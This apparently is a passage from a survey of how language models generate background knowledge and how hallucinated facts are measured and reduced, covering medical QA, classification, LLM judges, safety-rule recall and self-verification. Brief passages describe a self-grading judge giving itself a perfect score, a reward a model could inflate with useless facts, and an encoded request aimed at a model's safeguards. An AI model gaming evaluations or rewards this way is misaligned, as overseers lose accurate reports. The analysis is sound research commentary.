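1. The model writes background knowledge about the question, and a formula scores how factual it is. If the score is below a threshold, a prompt gives the model the score, tells it that the knowledge lacks strong empirical support and asks for a better version. This repeats until the score is high enough.
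2. The model answers the question in one paragraph, using the final version of the knowledge. An automatic measure scores how consistent the answer is with the knowledge, and the model revises the answer until it passes.
3. A program measures how close the answer is in meaning to the question. If they are too far apart, the whole process starts again.

The factuality score is

score = Σ log *P*(*k*ₜ | *k*₁, …, *k*ₜ₋₁, *prompt*)

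where *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on are the tokens of the generated knowledge. The prompt contains the question, some worked examples and a request for verifiable, objective facts. The score is high if a language model finds the text a likely response to this prompt.

A likely text can still be false. A model that has learned a common medical myth, for example, will probably give it a high score. The process uses no textbook or database, so the model that writes the facts also helps score them. As printed, the formula also favors short texts, because every extra token lowers the sum. A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, scores about −69. Cutting it in half raises the score to about −35, even if the remaining half is no more accurate.

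The main test used Med-NLI, in which a version of T5 trained on biomedical text scored each answer 1 if it supported the reference material, −1 if it contradicted it and 0 if it did neither. On PubMedQA, a set of questions based on the titles of research articles, the full method raised the average score from 0.4684 to 0.6380 for Vicuna, a small open model, and from 0.5850 to 0.6824 for ChatGPT. Scores also rose on the other four sets of medical questions, but often by much less. On MedQuAD, Vicuna's score rose only from 0.8411 to 0.8503.

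Ji and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table gives the PubMedQA scores for whole answers and for individual sentences.

| Method | Vicuna, answers | Vicuna, sentences | ChatGPT, answers | ChatGPT, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.4684 | 0.5919 | 0.5850 | 0.4199 |
| Background, with no scoring or revision | 0.4520 | 0.5799 | 0.5180 | 0.5942 |
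| Revision after a general request | 0.4940 | 0.6276 | 0.5520 | 0.6373 |
| Revision after naming the fault | 0.6320 | 0.5915 | 0.6708 | 0.5989 |
| Full method | 0.6380 | 0.6326 | 0.6824 | 0.6598 |

Writing background knowledge without revising it lowered the scores for whole answers, slightly for Vicuna and by almost seven points out of 100 for ChatGPT, so the benefit on this measure came from the revisions. For ChatGPT, however, background alone raised the sentence scores from 0.4199 to 0.5942. Because the two versions of the measure conflict this much, neither is a very reliable guide to how many false statements the answers contain.

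The ablation also doesn't separate the effect of revising the knowledge from that of revising the answer. It removed the scoring and rewriting of both, so some of the gain may have come from polishing the answer without improving the facts behind it.

The human evaluation is more direct. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compared each sentence of an answer with reference texts or websites. They marked a sentence as inconsistent with the facts if the sources contradicted it or did not confirm it.

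| Problem | Vicuna, direct | Vicuna, full method | ChatGPT, direct | ChatGPT, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent with the facts (% of sentences) | 8.69 | 7.38 | 8.06 | 6.33 |
| Unrelated to the question (% of answers) | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| On topic but no direct answer (% of answers) | 6.04 | 2.00 | 18.00 | 17.33 |

By this count, the method removed about 15% of Vicuna's false or unsupported sentences and 21% of ChatGPT's. This is some of the best evidence that a method based on generated knowledge can reduce hallucination, but the effect is much smaller than in the automatic scores and may be partly due to chance. The percentages fit a sample of about 150 answers per method, so the change in the last row for ChatGPT would be a single answer.

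The workers also had a category for generic sentences that make no claim, and a model can lower its share of false sentences by writing more of these. One example published as a success shows how this might happen. The question was whether hormones explain why men and women respond differently to injury and severe blood loss. Answering directly, Vicuna wrote what looked like a letter to someone called Nadine. With the loops, it wrote that the matter is complex and that the sexes may differ in blood pressure, organ function and hormone levels. The second response is more relevant, but it doesn't answer the question. The reference answer suggests that factors other than sex hormones may be responsible.

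In another case, Vicuna first answered that carbon dioxide in a premature baby's breath may not be a reliable guide to the level in its blood. After the loops, it answered that the two are correlated, which agrees with the reference answer.

### Generated passages for medical exams

Medical exams offer a simpler test because each question has one correct option. In *To Generate or to Retrieve?*, Frisoni, Cocchieri and colleagues (2024) built MedGENIE, in which a specialized medical model writes the background and a general model answers. The medical model was PMC-LLaMA, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 4.8 million academic papers and 30,000 medical books.

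For each question, the generator wrote five passages of about 200 words. It was given the answer options for three of them, so that it could cover each option, and only the question for the other two. The researchers removed any guesses at the answer. The table shows the accuracy of four readers, in percent, without and with the passages. MedQA contains questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, MedMCQA comes from Indian entrance exams, and the MMLU questions come from nine medical subjects.

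| Reader | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-chat | 36.9 → 52.6 | 35.0 → 44.8 | 49.3 → 58.8 |
| Zephyr-β | 49.3 → 59.7 | 43.4 → 51.0 | 60.7 → 66.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 55.1 → 64.7 | 53.5 → 54.1 | 70.3 → 70.8 |
| LLaMA-3-Instruct | 60.6 → 63.1 | 55.7 → 56.2 | 69.8 → 68.9 |

The weakest reader gained almost 12 points on average, and the strongest gained less than one. Frisoni and colleagues think LLaMA-3 already had a good medical background from its much longer training. All four readers are small and now old, and a current model would probably gain even less from this generator.

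Much of the weaker readers' gain probably comes from the specialist knowledge of PMC-LLaMA, which was larger than any of the readers and had been trained on practice questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. Frisoni and colleagues did not test how well PMC-LLaMA answers the questions itself, but they list scores for a smaller, 7-billion-weight version also trained on exam questions: 49.2% on MedQA, 51.4% on MedMCQA and 59.7% on MMLU. With the passages, LLaMA-2-chat did about as well on MedQA and MMLU and worse on MedMCQA.

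Generated passages mostly did better than retrieved ones. With articles from MedWiki, a medical selection from Wikipedia, LLaMA-2-chat scored 37.2% on MedQA, 37.2% on MedMCQA and 52.0% on MMLU, barely better than with no passages. Zephyr-β scored 50.5%, 47.0% and 66.9% with the same articles, and its MMLU score was slightly higher than with generated passages. Retrieval also did better on MedMCQA among very small trained readers, where VOD, which reads retrieved text, scored 58.3% and a similar-sized reader trained on generated passages scored 52.1%. MedWiki is only part of an encyclopedia, so the comparison is weak evidence about retrieval from better sources, such as current clinical guidelines.

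Frisoni and colleagues did not check whether the generated passages were true. They considered a human review but lacked the resources and expertise. Instead, they used a program that ranks texts by relevance, which put a generated passage first for 91% to 98% of the questions. They also had GPT-4 Turbo judge whether the passages supported the right answer. For 150 questions that Zephyr-β got right with either kind of text, the generated passages supported the right answer 93.4% of the time and the retrieved ones 76.2%. For 50 questions that Zephyr-β got wrong with both, the figures were 59.2% and 32.0%.

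These measures score a passage on whether it is relevant to the question and contains the answer. A passage could score well on both and still include a false dose or an invented side effect. The second set of figures also suggests that a supporting passage is often not enough, since the reader answered questions incorrectly even though the generated text usually supported the right answer. Perhaps other passages among the five made a wrong option look equally good.

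Frisoni and colleagues note that their generator writes a passage for every question, even when it lacks the relevant knowledge. They warn that this could spread convincing medical misinformation and recommend that experts review the output before anyone relies on it.

### Labels that hide their reasons

Classification means sorting texts into categories, such as true or false claims, hateful or harmless posts, or types of legal clause. False background knowledge is harder to notice in this task. A reader may spot a mistake in a paragraph about Noonan syndrome, but a label such as "false" or "hateful" looks the same whether the reasons behind it were sound or invented. If a program keeps only the label, nobody can later trace it back to a false premise.

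Luo and colleagues tested their generator on FM2, a set of claims that a model has to label true or false. They trained the generator on about 10,000 claims paired with evidence, and on 100,000 Wikipedia passages that it had to continue from the first sentence. InstructGPT then received the generated background, the claim and the question "Is the claim true or false?" The table gives its accuracy in percent.

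| Background given to InstructGPT | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.4 |
| Its own | 65.5 |
| From a trained retriever | 65.9 |
| From the trained generator | 67.3 |

All three kinds of background helped, but the differences between them were small. The test has 1,380 claims, so the trained generator's lead over retrieval is about 19 claims, which could easily be chance. Even the best score is not very high for a choice between two labels. The generator's size also mattered. When Luo and colleagues replaced it with an OPT model of 2.7 billion weights, accuracy was 59.6%, no better than without background, and an OPT model of 0.3 billion weights lowered it to 56.4%.

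One of their examples shows how a false premise could affect a label. The claim was that the story of *Goodbye, Mr. Chips* takes place in Canada. The background InstructGPT wrote correctly placed the novel's school in England, but falsely added that the film versions moved it to the Canadian Rockies. A reader that relied on the second statement could label the claim true, and nothing in the label would show that the Canadian school was invented.

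Another example shows that contradictory background can still lead to the right label. The claim was that *The Natural* is about a boxer, Roy Hobbs, who wins the heavyweight title. InstructGPT's step-by-step reasoning repeated that the book is about a boxer, but described Hobbs in the next clause as a talented young baseball player. It then correctly concluded that he does not win the title. Someone who saw only the label "false" would assume that the model had understood the book.

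As with questions, the overall benefit depends on whether true background corrects more labels than false background spoils.

### Rules for labels that a model confuses

In some tasks, the missing knowledge is about the labels themselves. A shop's catalog might have one category for "Women's Western Wear" and another for "Women's Ethnic Wear", and a model can't know from general knowledge where this shop draws the line. Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, had a model write rules for such cases:

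1. A program picks the ten labels closest in meaning to each training example, and a model chooses among them. The program counts which pairs of labels the model confuses most.
2. For every mistake on these pairs, a model explains what in the text points to the right label and why the wrong one was tempting.
3. The model condenses the explanations into a rule for each pair. If it confuses the labels in both directions, it merges the two rules into one.
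4. For a new text, the program again picks ten labels, then adds the label that the model most often confuses with each of them. The prompt includes these "confusion partners" and the rules for any pairs among the candidates.

One rule covered tablet cases, which the online shop Flipkart lists under both computers and mobile accessories. The rule assigned a case to mobile accessories if the text named a specific tablet, such as an iPad, and to computers if the text emphasized general materials, such as leather, or use with many devices.

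The table gives Macro F1 scores, in percent, for the model Qwen3-32B on 351 product categories from Flipkart, 134 academic fields (WOS) and 100 types of contract clause (LEDGAR). F1 combines a label's precision (the share of texts given the label that should have it) and recall (the share of texts that should have the label and were given it). Macro F1 averages this over all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

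| Method | Flipkart | WOS | LEDGAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels in the prompt | 65.5 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| Ten closest labels | 66.7 | 53.4 | 54.3 |
| Ten labels and confusion partners | 74.2 | 53.6 | 58.3 |
| Ten labels and rules | 68.8 | 57.8 | 55.9 |
| Ten labels, partners and rules | 76.7 | 57.7 | 58.9 |

Most of the largest gain, 10 points on Flipkart, came from the confusion partners, which put the right label among the candidates 98.1% of the time instead of 86%. The generated rules added only about two points without the partners and two and a half with them. On WOS, the rules accounted for the whole gain, but the full method did only about one point better than giving the model all the labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

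The model wrote these rules while looking at its own mistakes and the correct labels, whereas most generated knowledge is written from memory alone. The rules therefore contain information that was not in the model's weights. For example, the rule about tablet cases describes a convention of one catalog, which the model could not have recalled. The study shows that a model can turn labeled examples into useful written advice, which is a different skill from remembering facts.

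Rules written by one model also helped others. Gupta and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-235B, write rules for three models with 2 to 4 billion weights. On Flipkart, the rules alone raised these models' average from 59.9% to 64.0%, a larger gain than the 32-billion-weight model's. Adding the partners raised the average to 71.4%.

The method does not automatically verify the rules. The three researchers each reviewed 50 rules from Flipkart and on average accepted 87.3% of them. They rejected rules that were wrong, misleading, incomplete or unhelpful, so not all of the rejected 12.7% were false. The average Flipkart prompt contained about 28 rules, so if the sample was typical, three or four of them would have failed the review. The reviewers were judging their own system, and they recommend that an outside expert approve the rules where mistakes would be serious.

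A test with corrupted data gives some idea of how much bad rules might hurt. Gupta and colleagues replaced a share of the Flipkart training labels with random ones, then built the partners and rules from the corrupted data. Macro F1 fell from 76.7% to 72.1% with a fifth of the labels replaced and to 70.1% with half replaced, still above the 66.7% for the ten closest labels alone. RoBERTa, a small model trained directly on the same labels, fell from 81.7% to 40.9% with half replaced.

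This is reassuring about random errors, which rarely repeat and so tend to disappear when the model condenses many explanations into one rule. An error that people made consistently when labeling the data would probably end up in the rule. The test also changed both the partners and the rules, so it can't show how much false rules contributed to the fall.

On clean data, training a small model worked better than prompting with written rules in every comparison the researchers made. On LEDGAR, RoBERTa scored 78.1%, while the rules and partners scored 58.9%. The written rules are the better option when labels are few or unreliable, or when a company can't train a model. However, they made the average Flipkart prompt about five times as long and doubled the time to get an answer.

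### Background for hateful and harmful posts

Hateful posts often depend on code words, irony or references that a classifier doesn't recognize. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash write background for each post, covering the people and events it mentioned and any implied meaning. Their prompt didn't mention hate speech, so that Gemini would be less likely to reveal the label. A much smaller model then turned the post and the background into lists of numbers, which a simple classifier used to label the post.

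The best version raised Macro F1 from 0.72 to 0.75 on about 21,000 tweets from accounts linked to hate groups. Generated background did only slightly better than an older method, which reached 0.74 by looking up words in ConceptNet, a database of common knowledge. The gain on misogynous memes was up to six points.

How the classifier received the background made as much difference as having it. The best version converted the post and the background into numbers separately. Joining the two texts before converting them gave 0.73, probably because the background was on average more than four times as long as the post and outweighed it. When Gemini rewrote the post to include the background, the score fell to 0.71, below the score with no background.

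Gemini did worse when it labeled the tweets itself, scoring 0.70 on whether a tweet was hateful and 0.26 on the type of hate, where the best classifiers reached 0.53. The comparison favored the classifiers, because they had trained on thousands of labeled tweets and Gemini was given none. Still, the results suggest it makes sense to use a large model to supply knowledge and a small one to learn how a particular dataset uses its labels.

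*Read as You See* traces wrong labels to errors in the generated text. In this 2025 study of harmful memes, a small model that can process images describes each meme, and a language model that never sees the image decides from the description whether the meme is harmful. One meme showed Anne Frank, who died in a Nazi concentration camp, with an insensitive caption. The first model didn't recognize her, so its description didn't identify her. As a result, the second model could not connect the ash in the picture with the caption, and it mislabeled the meme.

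The failure here was an omission, but a false name would have had the same effect. The second model saw only the description, so it could not have corrected the mistake by reasoning. A model that also sees the original post might notice that the background doesn't fit. Some of the apparent errors in the study were matters of opinion, such as whether a meme about a politician is harmful or ordinary satire.

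A generator may also refuse to write about hateful content. In *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025), a model asked to explain a hateful meme instead apologized and wrote that an explanation could spread harmful stereotypes. An apology contains none of the information the classifier needs. The researchers solved this by telling the model to preserve offensive expressions and list the words that carried the hateful message. These instructions make refusals less likely, but by telling the generator what to look for, they might also lead it to describe a harmless post as hateful, an error that Brook and Markov's neutral prompt was meant to prevent.

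### Reference answers that a grader writes for itself

Developers often use one language model to grade another, because people can't read all the answers. Before grading, the first model can write its own answer to the question and use it as a reference. That reference is a form of generated knowledge, and the grade is the label in a classification task.

Suppose a judge model writes references for 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, while the model it grades answers 70 correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 14 right answers will fail because they conflict with a wrong reference. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, fewer right answers fail, but more wrong ones pass. In the extreme case, a model grades its own answers against references that contain all the same mistakes, and gives itself a perfect score.

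*No Free Labels* studies this problem and includes 1,200 hand-graded answers and a new benchmark of finance questions. According to a summary in *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a page by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, judges did poorly on questions they could not answer. Human-written references made the judges agree much more with human graders and reduced their bias toward their own answers. If so, a judge's own reference is least reliable on the questions it cannot answer, where it most needs one.

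*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) tested three older models as judges and found that a model could correctly grade answers to a question it had itself got wrong, as long as it was given the correct answer. This supports using references written by people, but a judge that accepts a true reference over its own answer might also accept a false one.

The more recent *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) suggests that judges do not simply accept the references they receive. It replaced correct reference answers with different ones and told the judges to grade by the reference, but they often graded by their own knowledge instead. Both findings can hold. The study acknowledges that the replacement answers sometimes looked implausible, which gives a judge more reason to ignore them than to ignore an ordinary correct answer.

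This resistance offers little protection when the judge writes the reference, because its mistakes usually agree with what it has already learned. For example, a judge that has learned something false about a drug might reject an absurd reference from someone else but would accept its own false one. Independent references are therefore most valuable where a judge is likely to be wrong, and a developer can find those cases by comparing a sample of the judge's references with experts' answers.

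### Safety rules recalled from memory

Some models also write down rules before deciding whether to help with a request. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models to do this:

1. Developers put the relevant safety policy in the prompt along with a request, and a reasoning model writes a trace that refers to the policy, followed by a reply.
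2. They remove the policy from the prompt and train the model on what remains. The model learns to produce the reasoning about the policy without seeing it.
3. They continue with reinforcement learning, in which another model that has access to the policies rewards good responses.

When it answers a user, the model recalls the policy from its weights. In one example, a user who ran a porn site sent an encoded message asking for a payment method that the police couldn't trace, and told the model not to print the decoded text. The model decoded the message in its reasoning, wrote "Let's check the policy", recalled that it must not help people break the law or avoid the police, and refused.

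OpenAI reports that its o1 model gave fewer harmful replies and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o and two competing models. This shows that the training as a whole worked well, but not that the model recalled the rules accurately, since a model can refuse correctly while misquoting the rule. The announcement gives no figure for how often the recalled rules matched the written ones.

Other researchers have trained smaller models to do the same. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) wrote policies for eight categories of risk, such as privacy, and paired each request with the policy for its category. They found that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to build a safety dataset for reasoning models. A model trained this way has to recall which policy applies as well as its content. If it mistakes a request to steal banking details for an ordinary question about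 writing emails, it may accurately recall a rule that doesn't apply.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studied weaker models that had learned from the traces of stronger ones, and attributed the unsafe behavior that remained after training to the original model. Such a model could state a rule correctly and still give an answer that breaks it, so a wrong decision does not always come from a misremembered rule.

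The closest evidence on misremembered rules comes from law. *CLaw* (2025) tested how well models remember Chinese statutes. For many statutes, even the best model correctly identified the paragraph or smaller unit a provision came from less than half the time. DeepSeek-R1, the best model overall, sometimes mixed text from different articles, changed a few words in a way that altered the legal meaning, or invented a provision. It also gave outdated versions of laws. A classifier that relied on text recalled this way could apply a rule that never existed or one that a legislature had since repealed.

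Models make similar mistakes when they cite law in long answers. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the laws and court decisions cited in 189 answers from three models. Overall, 14.8% of the cited laws and 66.9% of the cited court decisions were false. The table gives the percentage of all citations that were false with each of three prompts: the question alone, the question with worked examples, and the question with worked examples and the text of the law.

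| Model | Question only | With examples | With examples and the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.7% | 30.8% | 22.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.6% | 17.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

When given only the question, o3, the newer reasoning model, produced 445 real citations and 236 false ones, while GPT-4o produced 91 and 12. Counting only the real citations would have made o3 look much better. Supplying the law reduced the share of false citations for all three models, but none reached zero.

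*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a model misreads or omits part of the legal context, it usually reaches the wrong conclusion. GPT-4o, used as an automatic checker, missed many of the invented facts in the models' arguments when it had only one attempt.

Safety policies may be easier for a model to recall than statutes, because there are far fewer of them and developers deliberately train models on them. But policies change, and a model trained on an old policy will keep recalling it until it is retrained. Putting the current policy in the prompt avoids this problem, but it makes the input longer, and the model may fail to use the relevant part.

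## Tests of checking generated knowledge before it is used

If false background leads to wrong answers, removing it should prevent some of them. Researchers have tested this by choosing among several generated texts, by having models question their own statements, and by rewarding true statements during training. A model that checks itself can catch only the mistakes it makes inconsistently, while an outside source can correct a fact the model has learned wrongly.

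### Choosing among several texts

Gekhman and colleagues used their audit of reasoning traces to estimate how accurate Gemini-2.5-Flash would be if a filter kept only certain traces. The table shows the expected accuracy in percent.

| Traces kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Those that state facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Those whose facts are all correct | 31.3 | 59.8 |

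All three rows cover the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gains. On SimpleQA-Verified, requiring a trace to include facts added 2.3 points, and requiring those facts to be correct added only 1.1 more. On EntityQuestions, the two requirements added similar amounts.

The model that generated the facts also checked them, but it used web search, with a separate call for every fact, so the result doesn't show that a model can filter its own facts unaided. The method is also inefficient, since a system that can look up every fact in a trace could look up the answer instead. Gekhman and colleagues also didn't compare the filter with a majority vote over the same traces, which needs no checker.

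Two details affect the numbers. The checker had instructions to call a fact incorrect if it found no evidence, so some obscure but true facts probably counted as false. The simulation also left out 25 questions from one benchmark and 39 from the other because at least one group of traces was empty. A filter cannot select a trace with only true facts if the model never writes one.

Chen and colleagues tested selecting among whole passages. They had ChatGPT write five for each question, then used CONNER, their set of automatic measures, to pick the one with the highest combined score for factuality, relevance, coherence and informativeness. The factuality score depends on retrieved evidence, so this check also relied on an outside source.

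Selection raised "helpfulness" from 0.1461 to 0.2090. This measures how much better the reader predicts the right answer with the chosen passage than with irrelevant ones. A score of 0.2090 means roughly that the reader's prediction loss (the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability) was 21% lower with the chosen passage. But the validity of the final answers rose only from 43.45% to 44.28%, which would be about four questions in 500, because the right answer seldom became probable enough to replace a wrong one.

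The combined score is also a poor test of truth, because informativeness is higher for text that a small language model assigns low probability. In Chen and colleagues' example, "Chicago" scores higher on informativeness than "Washington" as the capital of the United States. Whether such a passage has the highest combined score depends on how much weight the other measures get.

Improving the prompt worked a little better. Using CONNER to choose the eight best of 30 worked examples for the prompt raised the factuality of ChatGPT's passages from 85.8% to 87.7%. The examples need checking only once, when someone builds the prompt.

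### A model that questions its own draft

The best-known check without outside sources is chain-of-verification, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested mainly on Llama 65B:

1. The model drafts a response.
2. It writes questions that test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft to fit the answers.

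For example, ChatGPT put Hillary Clinton on a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago, and then left her off the final list.

The third step has several versions. In the "joint" version, the draft stays in the model's input while it answers the checking questions. In the "factored" version, the model answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft. A further version adds a prompt in which the model compares each answer with the draft. The table gives the results for short biographies, where an automatic fact-checker with access to retrieved text judged each fact.

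| Method | Facts supported (%) | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | 71.4 | 12.3 |

Multiplying the columns gives a rough count of true and false facts per biography. With the best version, unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, while supported facts fell only from 9.3 to 8.8. This reduction in false statements is much larger than the one the medical self-reflection loops achieved in their human evaluation.

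The loss of correct answers was greater on lists of people by profession and birthplace. The most precise version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list but also cut right names from 0.59 to 0.38. On questions with several short answers, however, the factored version gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so the method doesn't work only by making the model say less.

Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute the gains to the model being more accurate when it answers short questions than when it writes long answers. About 17% of the names in Llama's lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. Part of this gap probably comes from the direction of the question. To list politicians born in Boston, the model has to recall people from a city, while a checking question gives it the person and requires the city. Calderon and colleagues found that many recall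 failures occur in only one direction, so a check can help by asking about the same fact in the other direction.

### Why a model repeats its own errors

A model checking its own draft may repeat an error it can see because, as in the snowballing experiments, it tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. This is why the factored version did better than the joint one. Yes-or-no questions cause a similar problem because they state the claim for the model to confirm, and ChatGPT tended to agree with such claims whether or not they were true. On a harder set of lists, precision was 19% with yes-or-no questions and 22% with open questions.

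Hiding the draft doesn't help if the model has learned something false. It will then give the same wrong answer in the draft and the check, so the check will seem to confirm the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns of this in fields such as engineering, where a model may lack detailed or recent information, and combines chain-of-verification with retrieval. The biography results support this combination, since PerplexityAI, a system that retrieves text, did better than chain-of-verification on very rare facts but worse on more common ones.

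Chain-of-verification was designed for checking answers, but a background passage has the same form as a biography, so a generator could check it in the same way before passing it on. This takes one extra prompt to plan the questions, one for each question, and one to revise the passage, though a program can run the question prompts in parallel.

### Training a model to check itself

A newer method, described in *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026), trains the model to check its answers. In the training examples, a model answers a question, answers a related checking question without seeing its first answer, and then answers the original question again. If its two answers to the original question disagree, it declines to answer. During training, a stronger model wrote the checking questions. The developers excluded false answers from the text the model learned to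 imitate, so that it would learn to check without learning the errors.

The table shows percentages on TriviaQA before and after training, for the version that excluded only the false answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 → 74.3 | 22.0 → 9.7 | 0.9 → 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 → 60.9 | 32.2 → 9.8 | 0.8 → 29.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 → 75.0 | 14.8 → 10.1 | 5.3 → 15.0 |

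Hallucination fell substantially for all three models, but so did accuracy. The check worked by making the models decline to answer, which also removed some correct answers. Before training, Qwen had correctly answered about a quarter of the questions it declined afterward.

Sampling several answers and declining when they disagree did almost as well as the trained check for Gemma, with 74.0% right and 11.3% wrong. For Llama, it cut wrong answers to 2.1% but also cut right answers to 58.4%. The trained check was less cautious, so which method is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

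The training also had no examples of how to handle an error the model makes every time. Altinisik and colleagues kept an example only if a right first answer had passed the check or a wrong one had failed it. They discarded cases in which the model was consistently wrong, because these would have taught it to trust a false answer.

### Looking facts up only when necessary

Retrieval can correct consistent errors, but irrelevant passages can also mislead a model that would have been right without them. *Self-Knowledge Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which InstructGPT correctly answered that a German Shepherd would be welcome in an airport, since German Shepherds are often guide dogs. After it received passages about the Old German Shepherd, a type of dog, it answered no.

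Their method tries to predict which questions need retrieval. They first had the model answer training questions with and without retrieved passages. They dropped the questions it got wrong both ways and labeled the rest "unknown" if retrieval improved the answer and "known" if it didn't.

For a new question, a program finds the most similar training questions, between three and ten of them. The new question counts as known if

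ℓ / (*k* − ℓ) ≥ *m* / *n*

where ℓ of the *k* similar questions are known, and the whole training set has *m* known and *n* unknown questions. If three quarters of the training questions are known, at least six of eight similar ones must be known for the model to answer from memory. For instance, InstructGPT had needed retrieval for three questions about whether something was a 19th-century work of art, so the program also retrieved text for a question about the painting *In a Roman Osteria*. Without it, the model took the title for a restaurant.

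The table shows average scores, in percent, over five benchmarks. In every row, the model wrote out its reasoning, so "never" means it relied on text from memory.

| When the system retrieved | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 65.48 | 67.89 |
| Always | 66.36 | 67.77 |
| When the model said it needed more information | 65.77 | 67.92 |
| When similar questions had needed it | 68.15 | 70.62 |

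Asking the model directly whether it could answer a question, to decide when to retrieve, was hardly better than never retrieving. When InstructGPT said it could answer a question from a test of common misconceptions, it was right only about 72–73% of the time. Its past results on similar questions were a better guide than its own answers about what it could do, but using them requires a set of questions with known answers.

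More recent systems use signals from inside the model or from the text it writes. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) measures uncertainty as the average improbability of the tokens in the model's own answer, and reports that accuracy without retrieval falls as this uncertainty rises. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (2026) trains small programs to estimate missing knowledge from the model's internal states. It reports gains of 4.7–5.9% over never retrieving and 2.1–3.3% over always retrieving. More elaborate methods are not clearly better. *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) cites a comparison of 35 methods in which simple estimates of uncertainty often did as well with less computation.

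A reasoning model can also decide at each step whether to search. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) bases this decision on a combination of the model's stated confidence, how well the search collection covers the names in the step, and whether repeated reasoning agrees. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts, this method scored 71.2% with an average of 1.8 searches, while an older method that searched 3.4 times scored 65.4%. This suggests checking only the uncertain statements in a passage of generated knowledge.

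### Whether a model can tell what it knows

All of these methods depend on a judgment that can go out of date. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, published in 2026, the title refers to a psychological term for the sense that one could recall something. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, measured it by asking a model whether it could answer a question correctly and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

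*J* = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no))

They then taught Qwen2.5-7B new facts by ordinary training on 5,000 TriviaQA questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 68.0% to 87.4%, but on other TriviaQA questions it fell from 67.2% to 54.6%. The chance that the model gave a higher *J* to a question it could answer than to one it couldn't also fell, from 69% to 52%, where guessing would give 50%. A company that trains a generator on its own field could have the same problem, and *J* would then be a poor guide to when to search.

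Fu and colleagues reduced the damage by separately training the model to judge whether it could answer a question, using versions of the model saved at different stages of learning. Before any training, the model said it could answer 68.3% of the questions it got wrong. After the full method, this fell to 43.2%, and accuracy rose slightly. The model also became more likely to say it couldn't answer questions it would have got right (18.4%, up from 12.2%). They propose using this judgment to trigger retrieval, but their main experiments test only the judgment, which would still let many false answers through.

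They also asked the model at several points while it was solving a mathematics problem whether it could solve it. As the solution got longer, *J* moved closer to a definite yes or no, which shows greater certainty but not necessarily greater accuracy. If the same happens with factual background, asking a model after it has written a false passage could produce a more confident wrong judgment than asking it before.

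### Rewarding true facts during training

Filtering requires several attempts and a checker for each question, so Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding models for true intermediate facts during training instead. Li and Ng (2025) had already developed such a method in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. They argue that rewarding only the final answer contributes to hallucination, because a model earns the full reward even if it makes a false statement while reasoning to a right answer. A model that always gives the same wrong answer also gets zero reward every time, so it receives no signal about how to improve.

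Their method, FSPO, uses a language model to compare each sentence of the reasoning with evidence from a source such as Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The reward is

*R* = *R*(answer) + (1/*N*) Σ *R*(sentence)

where *R*(answer) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *N* is the number of sentences. With three supported sentences and one contradicted one, a right answer earns 1.5 and a wrong one 0.5. FSPO also adjusts the training signal for individual sentences, so it can discourage a false sentence even in a response that reached the right answer.

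Under this reward, a wrong answer after four supported sentences earns 1, the same as a right answer after four neutral ones. A model could therefore raise its score by adding true but useless facts.

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* describes a method that needs no outside evidence. Hu and colleagues found that small models often misstate facts they know, so they had the model make eight attempts at each training question and judge whether each step agreed with the other attempts. Steps that agreed received a higher reward, and agreement with an attempt that had reached the right answer counted four times as much as agreement with one that hadn't. The table compares this method with others on Qwen3-4B-Instruct by the percentage of correct answers on three factual benchmarks.

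| What the training rewarded | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 65.00 | 45.90 | 16.40 |
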